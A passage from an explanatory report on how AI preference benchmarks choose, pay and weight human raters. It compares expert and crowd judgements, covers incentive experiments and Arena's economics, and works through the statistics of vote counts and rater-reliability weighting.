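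Hwang and colleagues similarly returned to 151 cases where an expert and the LLM judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. The expert reread the passage, with the judge's reasoning if available, and could keep the original answer, switch or call the difference subjective. Experts kept their original answer only 15% to 17% of the time. They were more likely to switch on questions near their field, and more likely to call the difference subjective on questions they had written. This suggests that experts make more correctable mistakes outside their speciality, though they may also have deferred to a confident explanation. The cases came from at most five experts, so the pattern may not hold for others.

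Highlighting can also show whether raters noticed the same things. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some raters labelled hateful and others merely offensive. The raters marked the words behind their decision. The marked words overlapped about as much in pairs who chose different labels as in pairs who agreed (0.586 and 0.568 on a scale from 0 to 1), so inattention is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. Preference benchmarks could ask raters to mark the passages that decided their choice too.

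The two kinds of disagreement also need different remedies. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate how toxic online comments were and how similar pairs of words were, and measured each person's uncertainty separately from disagreement within the group. Adding context to the most ambiguous items reduced uncertainty by 21% to 26%. For the most disputed items, guidelines written after a group discussion reduced disagreement by 11% to 22%. But adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% to 4%. More information may sometimes make it clearer that people hold different views.

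### Whose judgement does a label represent?

Arena's voters usually write their own prompts, so their votes reflect how satisfied they are with an answer. An expert's rating reflects how well the answer meets professional standards, so votes and ratings can't replace each other. An expert may know that an answer is correct but not whether it reassured the person who asked. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), outside readers were often wrong about the emotions that writers said they had felt. A favorable vote also doesn't show that advice worked, because people usually vote before they act on it.

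Expert and lay ratings of medical answers can conflict even when both are right. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated AI answers to patient-style questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. An answer that includes every warning and exception may be medically better but still confuse the patient. The study is small, and the conflict is not inevitable, since lay people put more trust in Gemini's answers when physicians rated them more accurate.

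*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also reports a mismatch, but it is less convincing. Lay people were most satisfied with AI replies about cardiology, while clinicians gave their highest marks to those about endocrinology. The lay scores for these two specialties were 4.09 and 4.00 out of 5, with margins of error of about 0.3 and 0.4, so their order could be due to chance. The lay raters were also volunteers, not the patients who had written the messages.

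Legal advice raises the same problem. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on an LLM's advice than on lawyers' advice. Their willingness doesn't show which advice was legally better. Suppose a client owes a freelancer a small sum. A lawyer might reasonably prefer advice that protects every possible claim, while the freelancer might just as reasonably prefer a short letter that could bring in most of the money this week. But if the freelancer doesn't realise that the letter gives up the right to the rest, their vote partly reflects that oversight, and the lawyer's objection should carry more weight.

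An LLM judge can't settle such conflicts neutrally, since the judges tested on MultiPref agreed slightly more with crowdworkers than with experts. Hwang and colleagues report that their judge agreed with experts more on questions near the experts' field (65.0%) than on questions the experts had written (57.3%). That gap could easily be chance, because the two groups had only 60 and 75 comparisons respectively.

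### What a benchmark should publish

The argument that Surge should release each judge's labels under an anonymous code applies to every benchmark. If a benchmark publishes only the majority choice, readers can't tell a unanimous result from a narrow one. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues could study those pairs only because the dataset's creators helped them obtain and release the individual labels. HealthBench published individual judgements with anonymous codes, which allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to find that differences in how strict physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels.

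The description of the rater pool should include its size, how the organisers recruited people and checked their skill, and whether raters wrote their own prompts. Results for each main group matter too, as the split between consultants and residents shows. In a small pool, broad categories such as "more than ten years' experience" would protect raters' identities.

Every agreement rate in a benchmark should come with the rule for scoring ties and a list of the systems compared. The benchmark should also include the share of comparisons in which raters chose opposite winners, because that figure doesn't depend on how much credit a tie receives.

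Finally, the benchmark should publish the time spent on each judgement, not just an average. Outsiders could then check whether quick votes favour longer answers or differ from slow votes by the same person.

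## What are raters paid, and does pay improve their judgement?

Raters' pay ranges from nothing to hundreds of dollars an hour. In experiments, higher pay can make people more careful when extra effort improves the result, as in searching a page for spelling mistakes, but it does little when they lack the skill. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with right answers, so it applies more to catching factual errors than to choosing between two good poems.

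### Free access, credits and cash

Arena doesn't pay its voters, but they get free use of leading models, including some that companies haven't released yet. Scale doesn't pay voters on Showdown either, but Gu told Bloomberg that contributors see voting as a perk because the models they can use typically cost "hundreds of dollars a month". That price overstates the benefit to contributors who would never have bought the subscriptions.

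Yupp, a site that launched in 2025, paid users in credits for rating AI models' answers. Failory explains that better feedback earned more credits, and that users spent credits to send prompts to hundreds of models. Later in 2025, some users could exchange credits for money. Yupp sold the ratings to AI companies.

Yupp had 1.3 million users in late 2025, by YesPress's count, but it closed on 15 April 2026. Briefly's *Yupp.ai shuts down less than a year after launching* reports that its founders said it hadn't found a strong enough market and that AI companies now wanted expert data and tests of AI agents. That can't be the whole explanation, because Arena's revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026. Companies were still buying ordinary users' votes from Arena, which had a famous ranking and didn't have to pay its voters.

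Crowdworkers usually earn a piece rate, a fixed sum for each task. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, this may be a few cents or a few dollars. Other raters earn an hourly wage. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, reports a median of $15 an hour. One respondent compares two versions of Google's search results side by side, which is much like rating for a preference benchmark.

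Professionals can earn far more. In January 2026, Mercor was advertising rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*). Mercor claimed an average of $86. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) describes bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors earning hundreds of dollars an hour in some cases, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure in its title.

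Those are the best-paid jobs. On 5 December 2026, the median of 3,262 advertised rates was $50 an hour, according to *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, on the job-listing site AITraining.jobs. *The AI Training Rate Card*, on the same site, compares the median rates that different companies advertise in the same field.

| Field | Highest company median | Lowest company median |
|---|---|---|
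| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of these gaps exist because the companies hire in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying company typically offers more than four times as much as the worst-paying for the same kind of work. Raters described as paid finance experts could therefore be earning $18 an hour or $180. The rates cover all kinds of AI training work, including writing example answers, so they are only a rough guide to what raters on a particular benchmark earn.

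### Does paying more improve the work?

In the best-known early study of this question, Mason and Watts (2009) found that higher pay led people to do more work but did not improve its quality. They ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk, one in which workers put traffic-camera pictures in order and one in which they solved word puzzles. Better-paid workers thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than the others. But people who earned money only after finishing a batch did better work for less money than people who earned a piece rate.

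Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* that higher pay can improve quality on some tasks. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would receive a guaranteed extra dollar. Others learned that they would receive it only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found.

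Workers guaranteed an extra dollar and workers who could earn it as a conditional bonus both found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. The conditional bonus was cheaper because only about half of the workers earned it, so pay averaged 97 cents instead of $1.50. Neither gain was far above what chance might produce, but a second task supported them. When workers had to spot differences between pairs of pictures, those earning $1.50 did better than those earning 50 cents, and those with a conditional bonus did best.

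In one proofreading experiment, offering a five-cent bonus for good work made almost no difference, but workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus. Small bonuses may explain why some earlier studies found that bonuses didn't work, since one of them had offered only three cents on top of a 30-cent payment.

The researchers then tried two more tasks and found a simple way to predict where a bonus would help.

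| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Did a $1 bonus for quality help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | Yes, 0.42 more found per minute | Yes |
| Spotting differences between pictures | Yes, 0.17 more right answers per minute | Yes |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear link | Little or no gain; accuracy was already 95.2% |
| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | No clear link | No, though accuracy was only 75.4% |

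The accent task is the most relevant to choosing raters. Workers had plenty of room to improve, but extra pay didn't help them make out words they couldn't already understand. Similarly, a bonus might persuade a crowdworker to check a date in an AI answer, but it won't give them the knowledge to notice that the answer has left out a drug interaction.

Before raising pay, a benchmark's operators could run the researchers' test by planting factual errors in a sample of answers and checking whether raters who take longer catch more of them. If they do, higher pay may help; otherwise, the money would be better spent on finding raters who know the subject.

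The test is less useful for matters of taste, because no one can count the right answers. Two of the designers who compared app screens might each spend twice as long comparing a pair of screens and still disagree. More pay could make each designer's choices more consistent, which a repeat test would detect, without making the two agree more often.

### Bonuses when there is no answer key

Ho and colleagues' bonus depended on how many mistakes other workers had found. For a preference benchmark, the obvious equivalent is a bonus for agreeing with other raters. This would discourage random clicking, but it would also reward people for guessing what most raters will choose, so agreement would rise even if nobody's judgement had improved. Someone who noticed an error that others missed would lose money by voting honestly.

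John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared 14 financial and social incentives on Mechanical Turk. According to a summary in Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers with no special incentive gave 2.08 correct answers on average, and the two best schemes added almost half an answer. One penalised workers for disagreeing with other workers. The other, the "Bayesian Truth Serum", also asks people to predict how others will answer and rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, which gives people with unusual opinions less reason to hide them.

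Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, tested incentives on a more subjective task, labelling the emotion in a text. They described each incentive in plain English instead of a formula. Wording based on a similar scheme, the Peer Truth Serum, improved the work only on difficult items. Their results were preliminary, and labelling an emotion differs from saying which of two texts one prefers. But the experiment suggests that a benchmark would gain most by using such incentives only for its hardest comparisons.

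Workers also respond to changes in pay. In Yin, Chen and Sun's *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, the size of a bonus made no difference by itself, but when workers did two similar tasks in a row, they put in more effort if the second bonus was larger and less if it was smaller. A company that cuts its raters' pay halfway through a project may therefore get worse judgements than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

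### Separating pay from selection, training and checks

A benchmark that pays professionals $100 an hour usually also selects, trains and checks them, so if its ratings are better, pay may explain little of the difference.

Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning workers to different payments, mostly after the workers had accepted the job, so their results show how pay affects the same kind of worker. Outside an experiment, a higher advertised rate also attracts different applicants, which can itself improve the ratings. This may be the main benefit of paying doctors well, since few would rate medical answers for $15 an hour.

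The risk of having poor work rejected may affect quality as much as pay does. In the proofreading experiment, the researchers told some workers that they would be paid if they found at least one mistake. Among workers offered no bonus, this group found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those who thought poor work might be rejected. That drop was about as large as the gain from tripling the pay. The comparison isn't perfect, because the instruction may also have suggested that finding one mistake was enough.

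Training can improve ratings too, as it did for the crowdworkers who practised rating supportive replies. Selecting raters helps only if the organiser tests them for the right skill and doesn't rely on their own claims to expertise.

The most useful experiment would be to screen and train a group of raters, then randomly pay half of them $30 an hour and half $90, with the same checks for both. Nobody has done this on a major preference benchmark. If the better-paid raters caught no more planted errors and were no more consistent when shown the same comparison twice, the organiser could pay the lower rate and hire more raters.

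### Rushing and idling

A rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison can double their hourly pay by working twice as fast. Mao, Kamar and colleagues measured this effect in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013), using a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A star's light dips slightly when a planet passes in front of it, and volunteers mark these dips on a chart. The researchers had added artificial dips to some charts, so they knew the right answers.

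They randomly assigned 356 Mechanical Turk workers to three kinds of payment and compared them with volunteers who had already marked the same charts.

| Payment | Earnings per hour | Seconds per chart | Marks that were correct | Dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 cents per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| 3.31 cents per chart | $5.58 | 21 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 8 cents per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
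| None (volunteers) | None | About 50 | 65.6% | 51.8% |

Workers paid per chart were the fastest and missed the most dips. Those paid per mark marked the most dips, but many of these weren't there. Workers paid by the minute were the most accurate, although they were idle more of the time (15%, compared with 10% for those paid per chart). Even excluding idle time, they spent about 50% longer on each chart.

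Pay is likely to have similar effects in a preference benchmark. Paying per comparison encourages raters to skim, which favours whichever answer looks better at a glance. Paying per written criticism would probably produce more criticisms, including some that the rater doesn't believe. Hourly pay is safer, but only if raters can take the time they need. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that companies paying by the hour may still set productivity quotas. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also found that, among American data workers whose employers gave an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

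The workers in Mao and colleagues' study considered more than their earnings, however. Many stopped early because they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some feared that the researchers would reject it and damage their record on the site, while others said they wanted to provide good data.

### Handing the task to a chatbot

Paid raters can also have a chatbot do the work. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from the workers' keystrokes and the style of the summaries that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a later study with other colleagues, they estimated the rate at about 30%. Asking workers not to use chatbots and making chatbots harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

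More recently, the sociologists Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero found that 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. People may under-report use they think is forbidden, so the true share could be higher.

These figures all concern writing, so they don't show how many raters let a chatbot choose between two outputs. A rater who only has to click on the better picture saves little effort by asking a chatbot. The temptation is greater when a rater must read two long reports and write a paragraph about them, as many expert benchmarks require. Organisers use written reasons to catch inattentive raters, but these are the part of the job that a chatbot can do most quickly.

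If raters do this, organisers are paying human rates for an LLM judge's opinion. The usual quality checks may not reveal it, because two raters who consult the same chatbot will often agree, and their explanations will be fluent and detailed. Organisers could check whether reasons were pasted in all at once rather than typed. They could also occasionally call a rater to discuss a recent comparison, since someone who read both outputs should remember something about them.

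### Do unpaid users judge more honestly?

Defenders of open voting can argue that its voters have no reason to cheat. Visitors to Arena ask their own questions and want good answers. They earn nothing by rushing or by using another chatbot to vote, and they can leave when they get bored.

The Planet Hunters results give this argument some support. The volunteers found slightly more of the dips than any paid group, and on the hardest charts their marks were more often correct than those of people paid per chart or per mark. They also took longer, though they may have spent some of that time on extra questions that the paid workers didn't see. But Planet Hunters has a core of keen amateur astronomers, some of whom write their own analysis software, whereas someone who visits Arena for a recipe may not care about the ranking.

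A visitor who wants a good answer may still not want to compare two answers carefully. Once the first answer has solved the problem, the visitor has little reason to read the second. Arena reveals the models' names only after a vote, so a curious visitor has a reason to vote quickly. Some unpaid voters plainly don't want an answer, such as those who typed "hi" a hundred times.

The case is stronger when users have something at stake and know enough to judge. A doctor who uses MedArena to help decide on a treatment has good reason to read both answers and notice a dangerous one. Even so, doctors on the site seldom explained their choices. People may skip the parts of rating that help only the benchmark.

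Rewards can weaken this honest interest. Once Yupp's users could earn credits by rating, some had a reason to ask questions whose answers they didn't need. Yupp tried to prevent this by giving more credits for better feedback, but it had to decide which feedback was better without an answer key.

### Low wages and short contracts

Crowdworkers' actual earnings can be much lower than the rates in job advertisements. UCLA Anderson Review quotes a letter from legislators that put the median wage on Mechanical Turk at $1.77 an hour. Kotaro Hara and colleagues calculated a similar figure, roughly $2, in 2018 from the records of 2,676 workers. The measurement is old, but the reason for the low figure still applies. Workers paid by the piece earn nothing for time spent looking for tasks, or for work that the buyer rejects. In 2021, Carlos Toxtli, Siddharth Suri and Saiph Savage found that 100 crowdworkers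 spent about a third of their working time on such unpaid activities.

Hourly workers may also go unpaid while they wait for tasks. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 26% of respondents spent more than eight hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. A worker who earns the median wage for the median 29 paid hours and waits another eight hours unpaid makes $11.76 an hour overall. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. One of the two organisations behind the survey is a union, which recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

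Screening can also take unpaid time. At Mercor, an AI interviews applicants and staff then review the interviews. If an applicant spends an unpaid hour applying and then gets ten hours of work at $50 an hour, they really earn about $45 an hour. Longer screening makes a rater pool more trustworthy, but it can also mean more unpaid time for applicants, including those who are rejected and earn nothing.

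For experts, the larger problem is that the work is irregular. Mercor said in January 2026 that it paid out about $2 million a day and had hired 30,000 contractors the previous year. If the money went to those same contractors, they earned an average of $67 a day each, less than an hour's pay at the company's average rate. Some work 40 hours a week, so many others must have had very little work.

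Pay can also fall without warning. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project with thousands of contractors and offered them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21 (Ngo, 2025, *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). Mercor said the project ended because its scope had changed. In May 2026, a worker filed a proposed class action claiming that the company had misclassified its workers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay in the United States. Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to private arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

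These conditions can affect the ratings as well as the raters. A feature by Josh Dzieza, quoted in Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), describes experts who heard at seven in the evening that new work was coming. One asked how long it would last, to see if there would be time to sleep, and colleagues swapped tips for staying awake. People who run a benchmark and advertise slow, careful judgement need to know whether their raters were working like this.

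### Is free access a fair exchange for a vote?

Arena pays its voters nothing, but its annualized revenue (a recent rate scaled up to a full year) reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in January. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors put in another $200 million in October and valued the company at $3.1 billion, nearly double its January valuation. Constantin reports that Arena's chief executive acknowledges the revenue depends on how much customers use the service, so it could fall quickly.

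There is a good case that the exchange is fair. Voting is voluntary and takes moments, and visitors get useful answers from models they might otherwise have to pay for. The public also gets a free ranking. Each visitor's share of the money would be small. Arena had more than five million monthly users by 2025, according to Asplund's analysis for investors, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*. If Arena divided a year's revenue equally among five million people and kept nothing to cover its costs, each would get $20.

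But most of those people vote rarely or never. By June 2026, visitors had submitted just over 10 million votes since the site began, and a year's revenue at the June rate would be almost $10 per vote. Someone who has voted carefully on hundreds of difficult questions has given the company much more than a visitor who came for one recipe, but both have received the same free access. Many chatbots also have free versions now, so that access is worth less than it was in 2023.

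The earliest voters have a particular reason to complain, because many of them probably thought they were helping open research, and they had no say when the university project became a company. They cast more than three million votes before Arena launched its first paid product in September 2025. Arena's customers mainly want fresh votes on new models, but the early votes built the reputation that attracts both voters and customers.

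Arena could easily afford to pay. Ten cents for each of those 10 million votes would have cost $1 million, or 1% of a year's revenue. The better argument against paying is that a fee per vote would attract people who want the money and encourage rushed and automated voting. Arena's own income creates a milder version of this problem. Asplund says AI companies pay according to how many votes and prompts an evaluation uses, so Arena earns more from many quick votes than from a few careful ones.

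Arena could reward its voters in ways that don't depend on how many votes they cast. The simplest would be to publish all the votes behind its public ranking, with personal details removed, as it promised in May 2025. Voters would then contribute to data that anyone could use and check, as they did when the site was a research project.

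## How many crowd votes is one expert judgement worth?

If raters make only random mistakes, one expert judgement is worth a handful of crowd votes, and the crowd is usually the cheaper way to rank models. If the crowd shares a bias that experts don't have, no number of crowd votes can replace the experts. The answer also depends on the purpose, because a ranking requires only accurate overall win rates, while training data requires the right answer on each item.

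### When mistakes are random

Suppose every comparison has a better answer and a rater picks it with probability q. Model A gives the better answer on a share p of prompts. It can win a vote because it was better and the rater was right (q × p), or because it was worse and the rater was wrong ((1 − q) × (1 − p)). Adding the two and rearranging gives:

observed win rate = 1/2 + (2q − 1) × (p − 1/2)

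Random mistakes therefore multiply A's lead by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that a rater is right. If A deserves to win 52% of the time and q is 0.75, A will win 51% of the votes. If raters guess at random, q is 0.5 and the lead disappears.

A smaller lead takes more votes to detect. For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error after n votes is about 0.98/√n. Setting this equal to the lead that remains gives the number of votes at which the interval just excludes 50%:

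n = 0.96 / ((2q − 1)² × (p − 1/2)²)

The table applies this to A's true win rate of 52%. The prices are illustrative.

| How often raters are right | A's observed win rate | Judgements needed | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52.0% | 2,400 | – | – |
| 90% (expert) | 51.6% | 3,750 | $4 | $15,000 |
| 75% (crowd) | 51.0% | 9,600 | $0.20 | $1,900 |
| 60% (careless crowd) | 50.4% | 60,000 | $0.20 | $12,000 |

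One expert judgement is worth about 2.6 votes from the better crowd and 16 from the careless one. At these prices, an expert judgement costs 20 times as much as a crowd vote, so the crowd stays cheaper until its accuracy falls below about 59%. The $4 price for an expert judgement is also low for careful work, since it buys less than five minutes at $50 an hour, the median advertised rate for AI training jobs.

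These totals are minimums. With these totals, chance will leave the result unclear about half the time, even if A really is better. An 80% chance of a clear result takes roughly twice as many judgements from either group, so one expert judgement is still worth the same number of crowd votes.

Agreement rates give a rough idea of whether accuracies of 75% and 90% are realistic. If raters' mistakes are unrelated, the agreement rate among the designers who compared app screens implies that they were right about 75% of the time, and the rate among SciArena's researchers implies about 90%. Some experts are therefore no more consistent than the crowd in this example, and paying $4 for their judgements would be hard to justify as a way to reduce random error.

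Small expert panels need more judgements than the formula suggests, because each person's taste affects many of them. Suppose 38 experts make about 100 judgements each, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two judgements by the same person. The standard adjustment multiplies the number needed by 1 + 99 × 0.01, or about 2, which raises the expert bill to $30,000. The adjustment makes little difference to a crowd whose members vote two or three times each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar effect. On one measure of error, the best number of raters per item in a dataset called DICES rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis tracked how each rater behaved across items.

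### When the crowd has a lean

In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points. The standard error of a win rate is about 50/√n points, where n is the number of comparisons. It falls below 1.9 points after about 700 comparisons per model, and from then on the choice of raters matters more than the number of votes.

| Comparisons per model | Random error | Typical total error, including the shift |
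|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.3 points |
| 700 | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 1.9 points |

The crossing point is rough because the estimate of the shift is rough. If random error contributed 0.9 points to that estimate, the crossing point would be about 900 votes, which is still below the minimum of 1,000 that Arena requires before it lists a model. If Arena's voters differ from experts as much as MultiPref's crowdworkers did, collecting more votes would not help much for any model on the site.

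A lean of this size can overturn the cost comparison. If model A should win 52% of the votes, a crowd that is right 75% of the time gives it 51%. If the crowd also leans 1.9 points towards A's rival, A's share falls to 49.1%. After 9,600 votes the 95% interval runs from 48.1% to 50.1%, so the result is unclear. After 100,000 votes it runs from 48.8% to 49.4%, so the extra votes, which cost about $18,000, make the wrong model appear certain to be better.

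Model A is better here only by the experts' standard. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) distinguishes panels whose preferences define the standard from panels used as a substitute for a correct answer. If the aim is to learn which chatbot the public enjoys, the public's preferences define the standard, and an expert panel is the biased one.

Converting expert judgements into an equivalent number of crowd votes can mislead when the two groups prefer different texts, as they did in the study of trained writers and general readers. For the quality of prompted AI writing, kappa was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the readers. When choices split evenly and mistakes are independent, kappa equals (2q − 1)², the same factor that sets the value of a judgement, so one writer's judgement carries about as much information as five readers'. Hiring five times as many readers would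 measure readers' preferences as precisely as the writers' judgements measure writers' preferences, but it wouldn't show which texts writers prefer.

### Ranking models or labelling items

A company that trains a model on preferences, or uses them to check an LLM judge, needs the right label for each item. Several crowd votes on the same item can provide it. The chance that a majority of five independent raters is right is:

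q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q) + 10q³(1 − q)²

At q = 0.75, this comes to 0.237 + 0.396 + 0.264, or about 90%. Five crowd votes, costing $1 at the illustrative price, therefore produce a label about as good as one $4 expert judgement.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) point out in *Get Another Label?* that extra votes improve a label only when raters are right more than half the time. On an item that fools most people, extra votes make the label worse. If each of five raters has a 40% chance of being right, their majority vote has only a 32% chance.

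For a ranking, those five votes are more useful on five different prompts. Detecting A's lead took 9,600 votes with one vote per prompt, but it takes about 19,000 votes on 3,800 prompts when each prompt gets five votes and a majority label. Repeated votes make each prompt's result more reliable but add no information about how the models perform on other prompts.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a general version of this for comparing two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories. For a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better program. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and one label per item was always best. Their simplest argument compares one label per item with three. Taking the majority of three labels increases the measured gap between the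 programs by a factor of at most 1.5, while using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

Their rule can fail if label errors favour the worse program, if majority voting improves labels mainly where that helps the better program, or if new items are expensive.

Evidence from human ratings supports this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. However, the better choice depended on the scoring method in the simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024). Using more items worked better when the researchers counted wins, but collecting more ratings per item worked better when they measured the average size of a model's errors.

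Collecting several votes per prompt can be better value than collecting one when new prompts are expensive. With raters who are right 75% of the time, five votes per prompt become better value than one when preparing a prompt and its answers costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a vote, or 33 cents if a vote costs 20 cents. Arena's visitors write their own prompts for free, so one vote on each makes sense. Several graders per task make more sense in OpenAI's GDPval, because professionals write every task.

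Sheng and colleagues found a similar pattern for training data. They simulated raters who were right 60% of the time on 12 datasets and trained a program on the resulting labels. When obtaining an example cost three times as much as labelling it, collecting five labels per example instead of one produced better programs on 11 datasets and equally good ones on the other. Even when new examples were free, adding labels to existing examples sometimes worked better than labelling new ones if the labels were poor and there were already plenty of examples.

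It also helped to choose which items to relabel. Spreading repeat labels evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7%, while concentrating them on items where both the existing labels and the trained program were uncertain gave 79.5%. Relabelling the items whose votes were most evenly split eventually did worse than spreading the labels evenly, because most of the new labels went to a few items and none went to items on which the raters had agreed on the wrong answer.

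### What happened when researchers counted

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, measured how many crowd workers' scores must be averaged to match experts' scores as closely as one expert matches the others. Ten Mechanical Turk workers scored each of 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative it was.

| Quality | Crowdworkers needed to match one expert |
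|---|---|
| Anger, disgust or sadness | 2 |
| Positive or negative tone | 5 |
| Joy | 7 |
| Surprise | 9 |
| Fear | More than 10 |

Across all seven qualities, it took an average of four crowdworkers to match one expert. Relying on that average can mislead, because even ten were not enough for fear. Their averaged scores had a correlation of only 0.689 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.711 between a single expert and the other experts. The whole set of 7,000 scores cost $2, which reflects pay on the site in 2008 more than what a benchmark should pay now.

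The crowd sometimes corrected the experts too. In a separate task, workers decided which meaning of "president" each of 177 passages used. Their majority disagreed with the expert answer key on one passage, by nine votes to one, where the key had wrongly labelled Egypt's president as the head of a company.

These tasks mostly had an agreed answer. On preference data, adding votes may not make crowd workers and experts agree. In MultiPref, the two groups sometimes picked opposite winners even when each was unanimous. *Whose Gold?* therefore warns that a stable ranking doesn't make the individual labels safe to use, however many models it includes.

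### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Majority voting gives careless and excellent raters equal weight. If three raters are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 85.5% of the time by Sheng and colleagues' formula, so the best rater alone would be more accurate.

Weighted votes avoid this. If the two possible answers are equally likely beforehand and raters make mistakes independently, the vote of a rater who is right with probability q should have a weight of ln(q/(1 − q)). The weights here are 0.4, 1.1 and 2.2, so the best rater outvotes the other two together. A rater who is right 90% of the time counts exactly as much as two who are right 75% of the time. A rater who guesses at random has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is more likely to be right.

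*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the weights without an answer key. It dealt with patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, and it commonly starts from the majority answer to each item.

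1. Treat the current answers as correct, and estimate how often each rater gives each label when each answer is the true one.
2. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving reliable raters more weight, then return to the first step.

The process stops when the estimates settle. It estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it can correct for someone who calls too many ties as well as someone who votes at random.

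The method relies on an assumption, stated in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), that raters' responses are independent of each other once the true answer is fixed. This assumption fails when most raters make the same mistake.

Suppose seven casual voters and three specialists judge 100 pairs of answers. In 30 pairs, the more polished answer contains a factual error that only the specialists notice. All seven casual voters choose the polished answer and all three specialists choose the other, so the majority is wrong. On the other 70 pairs, each voter is right 90% of the time, and the majority is almost always right.

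| Group | True accuracy | Accuracy judged against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Casual voters | 63% | 93% |
| Specialists | 93% | 63% |

The method would then give each casual voter about five times as much weight as a specialist. This would make the wrong answers look even more certain, and adding more casual voters would strengthen the mistake.

Similar methods for voting sites have the same weakness. *am-ELO* (2025) estimates voters' abilities together with the models' scores, removes voters with low estimated ability, and suggests rewarding people according to their ability. But it measures ability as consistency with the overall ranking, so a shared preference for long answers would count as skill, and a site could end up paying people for it.

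Dawid and Skene's method also needs several raters on each item and many items from each rater, but Arena's visitors typically vote only a few times, usually on prompts that nobody else judges. The method sorts items into fixed classes, and *AGORA* (2026), a study of combining LLM judges' scores, shows that if quality varies along a continuous scale, part of the method's error remains however many items it is applied to.

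A small set of expert labels solves the problem of shared mistakes, provided the experts don't make the same ones. Snow and colleagues used expert labels to measure each crowdworker's accuracy, then weighted the votes by it. Compared with majority voting, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by 3.4 points on putting events in order. In the example above, this weighting would reverse the weights, and the three specialists would outvote the seven casual voters.

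### A large crowd with a few experts

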